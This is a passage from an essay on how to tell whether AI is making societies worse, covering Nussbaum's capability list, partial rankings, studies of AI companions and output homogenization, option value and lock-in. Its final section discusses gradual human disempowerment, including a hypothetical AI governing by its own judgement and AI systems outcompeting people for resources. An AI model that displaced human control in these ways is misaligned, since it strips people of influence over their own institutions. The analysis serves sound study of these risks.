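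Alkire (2008), in *Choosing Dimensions*, identifies five ways researchers choose what to include in a measure of poverty. They use whatever data exist, make assumptions about what people value, adopt a list that already has public support, hold continuing discussions with the people concerned, or study people's values empirically. Few explain their choice, which makes the choice hard for readers to challenge.

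New discussions, studies and consultations would reflect values that AI had already changed. An older list with public support avoids this problem. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, so AI can't have influenced it. The Declaration includes the right to take part in government. But its drafters couldn't foresee what AI might threaten.

Different methods sometimes produce similar lists. According to a Pomona College course page, Robeyns worked with a diverse group of collaborators and still arrived at a list much like Nussbaum's. Alkire has used seven dimensions from the Catholic legal philosopher John Finnis, which include friendship and self-direction. Those two are close to Nussbaum's affiliation and practical reason, the capabilities most at stake when people turn to AI for company and advice. This overlap is some evidence that the two capabilities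 don't just reflect one philosopher's taste, although Finnis and Nussbaum both draw on Aristotle.

### Overlapping consensus

Nussbaum borrows an idea from the American political philosopher John Rawls to justify the list to people who have never read Aristotle. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) assumes that people in free societies will keep disagreeing about religion and the meaning of life, and that a government could end the disagreement only through oppression. But people may still agree on principles for their basic institutions, each for their own moral reasons. In his main example, one person supports basic liberties because their religion teaches toleration, and another because they share Kant's or Mill's ideals of freedom. A third has no wider theory but thinks political values such as fair cooperation normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

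Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that people keep only while it suits them. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both thought that rulers should suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, people would keep supporting toleration even if their own side came to dominate.

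Gradual disempowerment would test this distinction. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need the citizens' taxes and labour. If that were the only reason, political rights would be a modus vivendi, and they would weaken as AI made citizens less useful. If the people who run governments and companies support those rights on moral grounds, the rights might outlast the citizens' bargaining power. Many governments look after people with severe disabilities who will never pay tax, though often not very well.

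Nussbaum hopes that people with very different beliefs can accept the ten capabilities in this way. The Amish think it is wrong to take part in politics, but they accept that citizens have a right to vote. A woman who believes in female seclusion could support every woman's liberties while using few of them herself. On this view, the threshold doesn't depend on how any particular society used to live, so a critic who appeals to it is not simply defending the world they grew up in. Few past societies would have met it, since most denied women equal political rights.

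The overlapping consensus is still mostly hoped for rather than achieved. Alkire points out that public debate has not tested Nussbaum's list as thoroughly as it has tested human rights. It is also unclear who would decide whether to change the list when someone disagrees with it.

Some people will suspect the list is parochial. Nussbaum answers that the items are general enough for countries to interpret differently, so Germany can restrict speech in ways the United States might not. Sen adds that toleration and public argument are not uniquely Western. The Mughal emperor Akbar was legislating for religious freedom in India while the Inquisition was still active in Europe. Nelson Mandela first learned about democracy from local meetings in South Africa where chiefs and labourers could all speak. These examples show that such ideas have long histories in many places, but not that most people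 there ranked them as highly as Nussbaum does.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* also reports Alison Jaggar's criticism that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power. AI could make this problem worse, because the companies that build it would have much more influence than most of their users in a public debate about what belongs on her list.

### Ranking societies without exact weights

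People who agree on a list but disagree about how much each item matters can still agree about some changes. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, developed a similar idea for comparing different people's welfare. Economists had usually assumed that welfare was either fully comparable or not comparable at all, and Sen worked out the cases in between. The result is a partial ranking, which orders some pairs of outcomes and leaves others undecided.

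The invented scores below, out of 100, describe a society before it adopts AI and two possible futures.

| Capability | Before AI | Future A | Future B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | 70 | 68 | 85 |
| Practical reason | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Affiliation | 65 | 55 | 60 |
| Political control | 50 | 30 | 40 |

Future A is worse on every row, so it is a decline however people weight the rows, even if they disagree about the size of the losses.

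Future B has better health and lower scores for everything else. If h, p, a and c are the weights on the four rows, and they add up to one, the overall change is

15h − 5p − 5a − 10c

Someone who gives all four equal weight sees a small decline of 1.25 points. However people divide the remaining weight, Future B is a decline if health has less than 25% of the total and an improvement if health has more than 40%. Between those figures, the answer depends on how much they care about political control compared with practical reason and affiliation. A society whose members all give health between 10% and 20% of the weight could therefore agree that Future B is a decline without agreeing on an exact weight. Alkire quotes Sen as saying that a society can use such ranges of weights if they stay open to criticism and most people find them acceptable.

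Nussbaum's threshold can settle some cases that the weights leave open. If the threshold is 45 on every row, the society met it before AI, but Future B fails on political control, and no gain in health can compensate. But if the threshold is 35, Future B passes, so people who disagree about the weights may well disagree about the threshold too. Average scores can also mislead, because Nussbaum's threshold applies to each person, and a society that averages 60 may still have many people below 45.

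A threshold also misses losses above it. If political control fell from 90 to 46, people would have lost almost half of it without falling below a threshold of 45. Nussbaum can reply that the threshold was never meant to measure everything. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she declines to assess a society's overall quality of life, because that would require a complete account of what is valuable, which people with different beliefs couldn't be expected to share.

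The reply is fair, but people who want early warning of a decline need more than a minimum. They could combine the threshold with a partial ranking, under which the fall from 90 to 46 would count as a loss if nothing else had improved. Fisheries managers similarly set both a target and a lower limit for a stock. If something else had improved, people would again have to argue about weights.

### The Human Development Report 2025

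The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the best-known measure to come out of the capability approach, the Human Development Index. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. Sen, who helped develop it, describes it as a very minimal list that had to rely on available statistics. Of the four capabilities in the table, the index reflects only health. In Future B, it would rise unless schooling or income fell.

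The UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025*, subtitled *A Matter of Choice*, argues that AI's effects will depend on the choices people make about it. It recommends building economies in which AI complements people's work instead of replacing it. The report counts agency, meaning people's ability to act on goals they value, as part of human development alongside capabilities.

For the report, the UNDP surveyed about 21,000 people in 21 countries. Around a fifth already used AI, a share that has probably grown since. Half thought AI could automate their jobs, but six in ten expected it to benefit their employment. In countries with low or medium scores on the index, two thirds expected to use AI for education, health or work within a year.

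These figures are useful evidence of what people hope for, but weak evidence about agency. People may not get the opportunities they expect, and even if they have more options, they may have no say in what those options are. For example, a job applicant might use AI to apply for a hundred jobs instead of ten, while the employers' AI systems reject the applications by criteria that nobody can question. The applicant would have more choice but possibly less control, and neither the index nor a survey about whether people expect to use AI would show this.

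### AI companions and affiliation

If people turn to AI for company, and it makes them less lonely but leaves them with fewer human ties, have they lost affiliation?

AI companions can relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to one helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a separate week-long study, people felt less lonely after using the companion.

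Longer studies are less encouraging. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) report randomised trials with 3,532 people that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its user. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) compared a supportive chatbot with a randomly chosen fellow student among about 300 first-year students. After two weeks of daily messages, students who wrote to another student were less lonely than those who only kept a short journal, but students who wrote to the chatbot were not.

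The study closest to the question is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely, but they socialised less with other people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused either change. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier and to socialise less, but lonely people may have used it more.

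If AI did cause both changes, the fall in loneliness wouldn't show that nothing was lost. Psychologists commonly define loneliness as the distress people feel when their relationships fall short of what they want. Suppose someone has six close friends and would like eight. After years with an AI companion, they have three and would like four. The shortfall has halved, so they may feel less lonely, even though they have half as many friends. Loneliness scores can therefore fall because people have adapted to wanting fewer friends.

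Capability here means being able to have human company if one wants it. The number of friends someone has doesn't measure this either, because some people prefer solitude. A housebound person with no visitors may gain a great deal from an AI companion and lose nothing. Someone who stays in with an AI while friends keep inviting them out still has the capability. But if those friends have also turned to AI companions and no longer answer messages, that person has lost the capability, even if they are happy with their AI. Researchers could look for this loss by asking people how many others they could call on in a crisis, or by following people who give up their AI companion and try to make friends.

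Nussbaum's wording counts against the objection that an AI friend is itself a form of affiliation, since affiliation includes showing concern for other human beings. Her item on emotions also covers attachments to things. So on her list, an AI companion could improve a person's emotional life without providing affiliation. Someone who thinks AI systems have feelings might want to change the wording.

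Calling a contented person deprived may also seem paternalistic. Nussbaum answers that governments should protect the capability and leave people free not to use it. People may choose an authoritarian religion, provided they keep basic opportunities and are able to leave. The same would apply to people who prefer the company of AI. But friendship is harder to protect than the right to vote, because it depends on other people wanting it too. A government can't oblige anyone to be a friend, though it can pay for clubs and public places to meet.

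### When the consensus itself changes

Suppose that in thirty years most people think an AI friend is as good as a human one, and they revise the capability list so that affiliation includes both. By the new list, affiliation might be higher than ever.

Rawls's theory doesn't rule this out. An overlapping consensus can survive a shift in power as long as people go on holding the views that support it, but Rawls also expects people to revise their views. Someone who notices a conflict between their religion and a political principle they have come to value may adjust the religion, but they could equally adjust the principle. Rawls compares virtues such as tolerance and fairness to capital because they depreciate unless people keep renewing them by acting on them. If AI systems settled most disputes, people would get less practice at meeting one another halfway.

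Nussbaum (2014) argues that having capabilities encourages people to hope and keeps them from lowering their expectations. If that is right, people who lose capabilities may become less likely to expect them, and so less likely to notice the loss.

A consensus among several moral views may still be harder to shift than a single view, because people support it for different reasons. An argument that persuades a Kantian to give up on affiliation may not persuade a Catholic. If Kantians and Catholics both gave it up within a few years of AI companions becoming popular, that would point to a common cause worth investigating. The cause could be a good argument, or the influence of an AI they all use.

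Sen offers another safeguard. Following Adam Smith, he argues that people can judge their own values properly only by looking at them from a certain distance, as people elsewhere would. People in a society where AI companions are rare could notice what people in a society full of them no longer see. Outsiders might also question some of the older values that insiders want to protect. This works only while some societies still differ enough to provide an outside view.

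## Loss of diversity and of reversibility as signs of decline

The value of an outside view suggests that loss of diversity and loss of reversibility can serve as warning signs of decline, and they seem neutral about whose values are right. A society that is unsure of its values has reason to preserve alternatives, in case one turns out to be better, and to make sure it can correct its mistakes. A Catholic, a Kantian and an enthusiast for AI advice could all accept this if they admit they might be wrong.

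### Counting views

Ecologists have a standard way to measure diversity, which also works for opinions. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of people who hold each view, the effective number of views is the exponential of Shannon entropy:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Jost and González-Oreja, in *Midiendo la diversidad biológica*, explain an effective number (D) as the number of equally common species that would be as diverse as the real mixture. Four views with 25% each give an entropy of ln 4, so D is 4. If the shares are 70, 10, 10 and 10%, the entropy is 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94, and D is about 2.6. People still hold four views, but the society is about as diverse as one split evenly among two or three.

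Shannon entropy is one of many measures of diversity. The general formula is (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), where pᵢ is the share of view i and a higher q gives rare views less weight. At q = 0 the formula counts the views, and as q approaches 1 it approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy.

| Shares | q = 0 | q = 1 (Shannon) | q = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25, 25, 25, 25% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10% | 4 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
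| 50, 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A society that moved from the middle row to the bottom one would lose diversity by the Shannon measure but gain a little at q = 2. Choosing between the two measures means deciding how much small minorities matter. Both also depend on what counts as a separate view, since ten Protestant churches could be ten views or one. These choices make the index less neutral than it looks, even leaving aside whether diversity is good.

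### Changes that are hard to undo

A change is reversible if people could restore the earlier condition without unbearable hardship. It shows hysteresis if removing the cause doesn't remove the effect. A society's condition then depends on its history as well as its present circumstances.

The ten people who gave up their friends' advice for an AI's advice, which was worth 60 points, are an example. The tenth person's friends used to give advice worth 95, but because the other nine people have switched, that advice would now be worth only 50. Anyone else who went back alone would get less. So if the AI's advice gets worse, all ten stay with it until it is worth less than 50. They would stay even at 51, although their friends' advice used to be worth 77 on average and a group that had never switched would happily keep asking friends.

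Economists have worked out how much avoiding an irreversible change can be worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that waiting can be the better choice in decisions such as whether to develop wild land, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if people are uncertain, can't undo the decision, and will learn something by waiting.

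Suppose a town is considering whether to close its human court for good and use AI judges. In the first period, AI judges would be 10 points better than human ones. In the second, they would be either 40 points better or 30 points worse, with equal probability, and by then the town would know which.

| Choice | First period | Second period, good case | Second period, bad case | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
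| Close the court now | 10 | 40 | −30 | 15 |
| Keep it open, then decide | 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

The town should wait. Without the chance to learn, waiting would be worth 5 points, the average of 40 and −30. The chance to learn raises that to 20, so the quasi-option value is 15. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this value of learning from the net value of preservation, which here is 20 − 15 = 5.

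The result depends on how much the town would lose by waiting. If AI judges were more than 15 points better in the first period, the town should close the court at once. If it could reopen the court later, it should try AI judges now, for an expected total of 30. Bostrom and Ord were right that uncertainty alone is no reason to keep the status quo, but it can be a reason when the change is irreversible.

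The calculation also assumes that the town will judge better later than it does now. That is reasonable if the town is waiting for figures on wrongful convictions. But if it is waiting to see whether residents come to like AI judges, the "good case" could be a change in their values, and people would disagree about whether the town had learned anything.

### Sameness in what AI systems write

AI systems could all write alike while the people who use them go on disagreeing, so evidence about the systems isn't automatically evidence about their users. The best-known study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), covers only the systems. The researchers had more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. The requests were based on ones that people had made to chatbots, such as a request for a motto. The researchers compared the answers by converting them into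 embeddings, lists of numbers meant to capture meaning. Identical embeddings have a similarity of 1. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models' answers were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same nine-word motto.

A similarity score of 0.8 means little without a comparison. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe this as only a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three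 times as often, so some of the convergence remains by this stricter test.

Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated an effective number. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and sorted the 750 answers by what they compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23, but that included answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, it was just 1.86.

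People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so it is still unclear whether their metaphors would be any more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of those they received. If this is common, researchers may find it increasingly hard to establish a reference state for human diversity.

### Sameness in what people produce with AI

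Uniform AI output matters more if it ends up in people's own work. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, describe how that could happen. Models learn to predict likely words, which favours common expressions over unusual ones. People who write with them pick up the same habits, and future models learn from what those people write. Sourati and colleagues expect this to narrow perspectives and reasoning as well as language, and to pull people towards the norms of wealthy English-speaking groups. But much of the evidence they review on perspectives concerns opinions in model output, not users' own opinions.

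Experiments support a modest version of the claim. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis of 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI, found a small but statistically significant loss of diversity. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the loss at d = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation. Some individual results are much larger. *AI and jobs* (2025) reports a reanalysis in which only 6% of toy ideas from ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of human ideas. It also describes 52,000 chess players who used AI analysis and played better, but whose openings became more alike.

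Whether AI reduces the diversity of ideas depends largely on what people leave to it. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that the range of metaphors narrowed when AI supplied the ideas, but not when people supplied them and AI polished the wording. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports that people's ideas became more diverse after they worked with an AI that asked questions instead of making suggestions.

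The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 machine-learning contests between 2019 and mid-2026. Programmers often make random steps repeatable by setting a "seed". The number is arbitrary, but many choose 42 because of a joke in a novel by Douglas Adams. By May 2026, 91.9% of submissions with a seed used 42. Variable names and routine code also became more alike after ChatGPT's release, but Burtch found no significant convergence in how people approached the problems. In contests where people used more AI, approaches were slightly more similar by one measure but not by another.

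Burtch's explanation is that programmers tell the AI which method to use and leave the details to it. If that is right, people who ask an AI for help phrasing a difficult letter may keep their own moral views, while those who ask it what they ought to do are more likely to end up with the same answers.

In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservative Reddit users had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressive users hadn't. Liu withdrew the claim that November in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026). The measure gave longer comments higher similarity scores. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, so their scores fell and then levelled off, which looked like a break in the trend. With length held fixed, the effect disappeared across all six million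 comments.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show how much text length affects measured similarity. They cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths and found that similarity was 0.904 at 10 words and 0.968 at 150, a difference eight times the size of the supposed homogenization effect. They did find that left-wing and right-wing comments had become more alike, but this happened between 2019 and 2022 and ended before ChatGPT was released. Anyone who compared only 2019 with 2025 might have blamed AI for the change.

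### Sameness in what people believe

There is less evidence about people's actual views. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, which combines both warning signs. They suspect that chatbots could cause it through double counting. A chatbot learns an opinion from its users and repeats it to them, and they take this as independent confirmation. Their increased confidence then becomes evidence for the next version of the chatbot.

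In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. If λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI, the group settles on a false answer whenever

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, the condition is met if both kinds of trust are slightly above 0.1, where 1 would mean trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so a chatbot with millions of users doesn't automatically meet the condition. Fact-checking and other independent evidence could also interrupt the loop. The model is about questions with a true answer, and it is uncertain how far it applies to values.

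Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about topics such as population decline. Opinions converged on an extreme for all four topics tested. But a small language model simulated all the people, so the result may show only how that model responds to its own output.

Their real-world data came from 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the concepts in people's messages were, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary.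 Messages to a chatbot are also an indirect guide to people's values, because someone can raise fewer moral topics without changing their mind about any of them.

An experiment on people's stated opinions found no convergence. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six leading chatbots about policy proposals or, in the control group, about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Yet the standard deviation of their opinions, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by about 0.1. The rise wasn't clearly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), and a single conversation of about ten minutes can't reveal slow effects.

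AI can also bring people with different opinions together. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, let 711 people discuss controversial topics online and move freely between small groups. When an AI suggested messages that took account of the other members' perspectives, people became less likely to sort themselves into like-minded groups. Suggestions based only on the user's own view made little difference. A minority view is more useful to a society if the majority hears it, even if the number of opinions stays the same.

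Several AIs with different outlooks could increase diversity. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* found that a chatbot built around moral rules and one built around good consequences shifted their users' moral views in different directions.

Values were already changing before chatbots became common. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. Values diverged worldwide, especially on tolerance and self-expression, but neighbouring countries became more alike. Whether diversity declined therefore depends on whether one compares neighbours or continents. And if values would have continued to diverge without AI, AI could have a large homogenising effect even if diversity stayed the same.

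There is good evidence that AI systems write alike and some evidence that people's ideas become less varied when AI supplies them. There is little evidence so far that AI has made people's values converge.

### When less diversity is an improvement

Even if surveys did show convergence, it wouldn't follow that anything had gone wrong, as the abolition of slavery shows. If half of a society accepts slavery and half rejects it, the effective number of views is 2. If the split moves to 1% accepting and 99% rejecting, the number falls to 1.06. Diversity has fallen by almost half, but nearly everyone today would call this change one of the clearest cases of moral progress. Qiu and colleagues give slavery as an example of a harmful belief on which a population might converge, so they evidently rely on more than diversity to tell harmful convergence from beneficial convergence.

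Abolition increased diversity in other ways, because millions of people could now decide how to live. A defender of diversity could point to this, but preferring diversity of lives to diversity of opinions about slavery already means taking a moral position. The defender could also argue that a society only needs to remember the alternatives, and libraries still hold slaveholders' arguments. But by that standard, a society in which everyone consulted an AI instead of friends would have lost nothing as long as someone had written down how friends used to give advice.

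Researchers also disagree about whether a narrower range of ordinary political opinions is a bad sign. Hewitt and colleagues compared their chatbots with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens studies an issue, questions experts and discusses it in small groups. These polls reduced the standard deviation of opinions by 0.13. People who study polarisation would usually welcome that, but someone watching for lock-in might see it as a warning.

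Loss of reversibility has similar counterexamples. People entrench rights so that a later majority can't easily remove them. Any 13 of the 50 states could block repeal of the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States in 1865, and few people regard this as a defect. Yet in 1861 Congress had approved an amendment that would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery in the states, though too few states ratified it. Both amendments were meant to be irreversible, so judging which one was good requires a view about slavery.

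One argument for entrenching some rights is that they keep other mistakes correctable. A society that protects free speech and elections can change its mind about almost everything else. The argument also works well for the ban on slavery, since enslaved people couldn't vote or complain safely. It is weaker for rights that have little to do with correcting errors, such as a right to a decent burial.

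### Whether variety is good in itself

Conservationists have also disagreed about whether diversity is valuable in itself or for what it makes possible. The 1992 UN convention on biological diversity affirms its "intrinsic value", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Environmental Ethics* notes. Others value biological diversity because it keeps options open for future generations, which is similar to the argument for diversity of opinion.

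In *What's So Good About Biodiversity?* (2012), Donald Maier examined the usual arguments for biodiversity's value and found none convincing. Carlos Santana argued in 2014 that conservation biology should give up the concept because it is neither scientifically useful nor a good conservation target. *In defence of biodiversity* replies that neither objection succeeds if biodiversity has several dimensions instead of a single score.

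Smallpox is a hard case for anyone who values variety for its own sake. Its eradication by 1980 removed a distinct form of life from the wild, and hardly anyone wants it back. Two laboratories still keep samples, partly for research, so people have preserved the option without the disease. A society could similarly keep the arguments for slavery on record without practising it. But someone still has to decide which alternatives to keep only on record and which to keep in practice, and they can't decide this by counting variants.

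### What convergence is evidence of

The two signs can still be useful if people treat them as a reason to investigate. The most important question is whether people reached the same view independently. Suppose five advisers each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If all five repeat what one AI told them, the majority will still be right only 70% of the time, although their agreement looks just as impressive. So widespread agreement on a moral view is better evidence for it if people reached it independently.

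This argument works only if there is a right answer for the advisers to find. It therefore appeals more to a moral realist than to a relativist, though both could accept it for factual matters such as whether a policy reduces crime.

The signs can also justify precautions that sacrifice little. Suppose the town sends a tenth of its cases to human judges and the rest to AI. It gives up 1 of the 10 points it would have gained in the first period. If that keeps enough judges in practice to reopen the court later, the expected total is 9 + 20 = 29, much better than closing the court or waiting. People who disagree about AI judges could all support this precaution. But their support wouldn't mean that the town had declined, or that it would decline without the precaution.

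### Lock-in and drift

Some writers fear that AI will freeze people's values, and others fear that it will let them drift. Qiu and colleagues worry about beliefs that nobody can dislodge, whereas Robin Hanson worries about values that change too fast for anyone to find out whether they work. A writer who called all stable values lock-in and all changing values drift could describe any future as a decline.

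The two fears are compatible if a single standard says when change is good and when stability is. With slavery, most people have one:

| | Opinion changes | Opinion stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most people accept slavery | Progress | Harmful lock-in |
| Most people reject slavery | Harmful drift | Worth protecting |

All four verdicts follow from the belief that slavery is wrong, and none could be reached by counting opinions or measuring how fast they change. People would disagree about how to fill in the table for AI advice.

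In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill tries to avoid choosing particular values by arguing that people should keep their options open until they understand morality better. He uses the abolition of slavery to show how contingent moral progress can be. But he accepts that keeping options open leads to a paradox, because people may have to lock in some institutions, such as ones that protect free debate, to prevent a worse lock-in of values.

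The most promising single standard is probably an extension of the process test, under which values should change when people find good reasons to change them and otherwise stay the same. Lock-in and harmful drift are both failures to respond to reasons. This standard explains why abolitionists were right to want change in 1800 and why their successors are right to resist it now. It also provides a fair test for AI advice, which could make people more or less responsive to reasons. But people have to agree on what counts as a good reason, and a slaveholder in 1800 would have said he had many good reasons to keep slavery.

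## Measuring human influence

People who disagree about what counts as a good reason can still investigate whether people's wishes and actions affect what happens, instead of whether things are worse. To do this, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened if people had wanted or done something else.

### Responsiveness to public opinion

A hypothetical legislature considers 200 proposals, half popular and half unpopular. It adopts 60 of the popular ones and 30 of the unpopular ones. If public support causes this difference, it raises a proposal's chance of adoption from 30% to 60%, so the legislature's responsiveness is 30 percentage points. A generation later, officials rely on AI systems to draft and assess proposals, and the legislature adopts 45 of the popular ones and 40 of the unpopular ones. Responsiveness has fallen to 5 points.

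Citizens could easily miss this decline in their influence. The legislature passes almost as many laws as before, 85 instead of 90. The public still gets its way on 105 of the 200 proposals, down from 130, but it would get its way on about 100 if each proposal were decided by a coin toss.

Popular proposals may be adopted more often than unpopular ones even if public opinion has no influence. An AI that governed by its own judgement might adopt 90 of the popular proposals and 10 of the unpopular ones because it usually agreed with the public. The gap would be 80 points, yet the AI would have made the same decisions if the public had wanted the opposite. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found a similar problem in human government in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which covers 1,779 proposed policy changes. The US government was more likely to adopt policies that average Americans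 favoured, but this link almost disappeared after they accounted for what affluent Americans and interest groups wanted. Critics replied that average and affluent Americans agree about most policies, which makes it hard to separate their influence. If Gilens and Page are right, average citizens had little independent influence over policy even before AI.

Experiments come closer to showing what officials would do if public opinion were different. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) surveyed people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent randomly chosen state legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Researchers could similarly give a government's AI systems different poll results and check whether their recommendations change.

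The direction of the effect matters as well as its size. If public support lowered a proposal's chance from 60% to 30%, people's wishes would make as much difference as if support had raised it from 30% to 60%, but the result would not be democratic. Responsiveness could also stay high even if a company's chatbots had persuaded people to want the policy, because the score doesn't account for where people's wishes came from.

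### Economic, cultural and political indicators

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for the economy, culture and the state. Most of them measure how much of an activity people still carry out, on the assumption that influence depends on participation.

Labour's share of income is the obvious starting point for measuring human influence in the economy. In the cited data, the US share barely changed in more than a century. The source dates from 2024, so it can't show the effect of the AI agents that companies have adopted since.

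A falling labour share would show that workers were getting less of total income, but not who was getting the rest. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income goes to human owners of capital. In an economy where everyone earns the same wage and the richest tenth of people own 90% of the capital, the other nine tenths receive 58% of all income when labour's share is 60%, but only 26% when it is 20%. Humans would still receive all the income after such a fall, but most people's share would have shrunk by more than half.

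Kulveit and colleagues would also like to measure AI's share of output separately from that of labour and capital, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. It can be hard to tell who mainly made a decision. A bank might record that a human approved every loan, even if that person followed the AI's recommendation in 998 cases out of 1,000. The recommendations may have been good, or the person may have stopped checking them. The bank could find out by mixing in 50 deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many the person rejects.

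For culture, they propose comparing how much widely consumed content people create with how much AI creates. The streaming service Deezer gives such figures for music in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026). It reports receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks make up only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If 85% are still fraudulent, genuine plays of AI tracks would be less than half a percent of all streams.

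Uploads measure how much music AI supplies, and streams are closer to what people listen to. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people who keep their wealth will go on shaping culture through demand, even if AI dominates supply, and so far the Deezer figures fit that view. But Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so the low share of streams partly reflects company policy. The figures also leave out songs that people made with some help from AI. And they don't measure how far listeners choose their own music, because a song by a human band counts as human culture even if an algorithm picked it for every listener.

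Other proposals for culture include tracking how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. AI models could also be tested on how well they move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or create new ideologies, though this would measure their potential to influence a culture rather than their influence so far.

For the state, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex legislation is, what part AI plays in courts, policymaking and security, and how effectively democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. The last of these is close to responsiveness as defined above. Complexity stands in for whether people can understand the law, but it is a poor measure of human influence. Tax codes were hard to understand long before AI, and a government run by AI could impose a simple rule that nobody could change.

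Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. None of these shares is enough on its own to make that distinction. An architect who lets AI draw every plan may have either more or less control over the finished building than one who draws by hand.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative and absolute disempowerment differ in what people can still afford. Suppose people control all 100 units of spending in an economy, and later control 300 units while AI systems control 2,700. If prices haven't changed, people can buy three times as much as before, but they are relatively disempowered because their share of spending has fallen to 10%. Now suppose AI systems compete with people for land, energy and raw materials until everything people need costs six times as much. People's 300 units then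 buy only half of what 100 units once did. If that no longer covers their basic needs, the disempowerment is absolute.

A state could look impressive during the relative stage. Kulveit and colleagues expect that crime and petty corruption might fall and public services improve, while politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

They compare human culture under AI to the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work, share cultural knowledge more widely and build stronger ties between tribes. Yet these peoples' cultures remain marginal within the modern states around them. Human culture might similarly flourish while most cultural change happened among AI systems.

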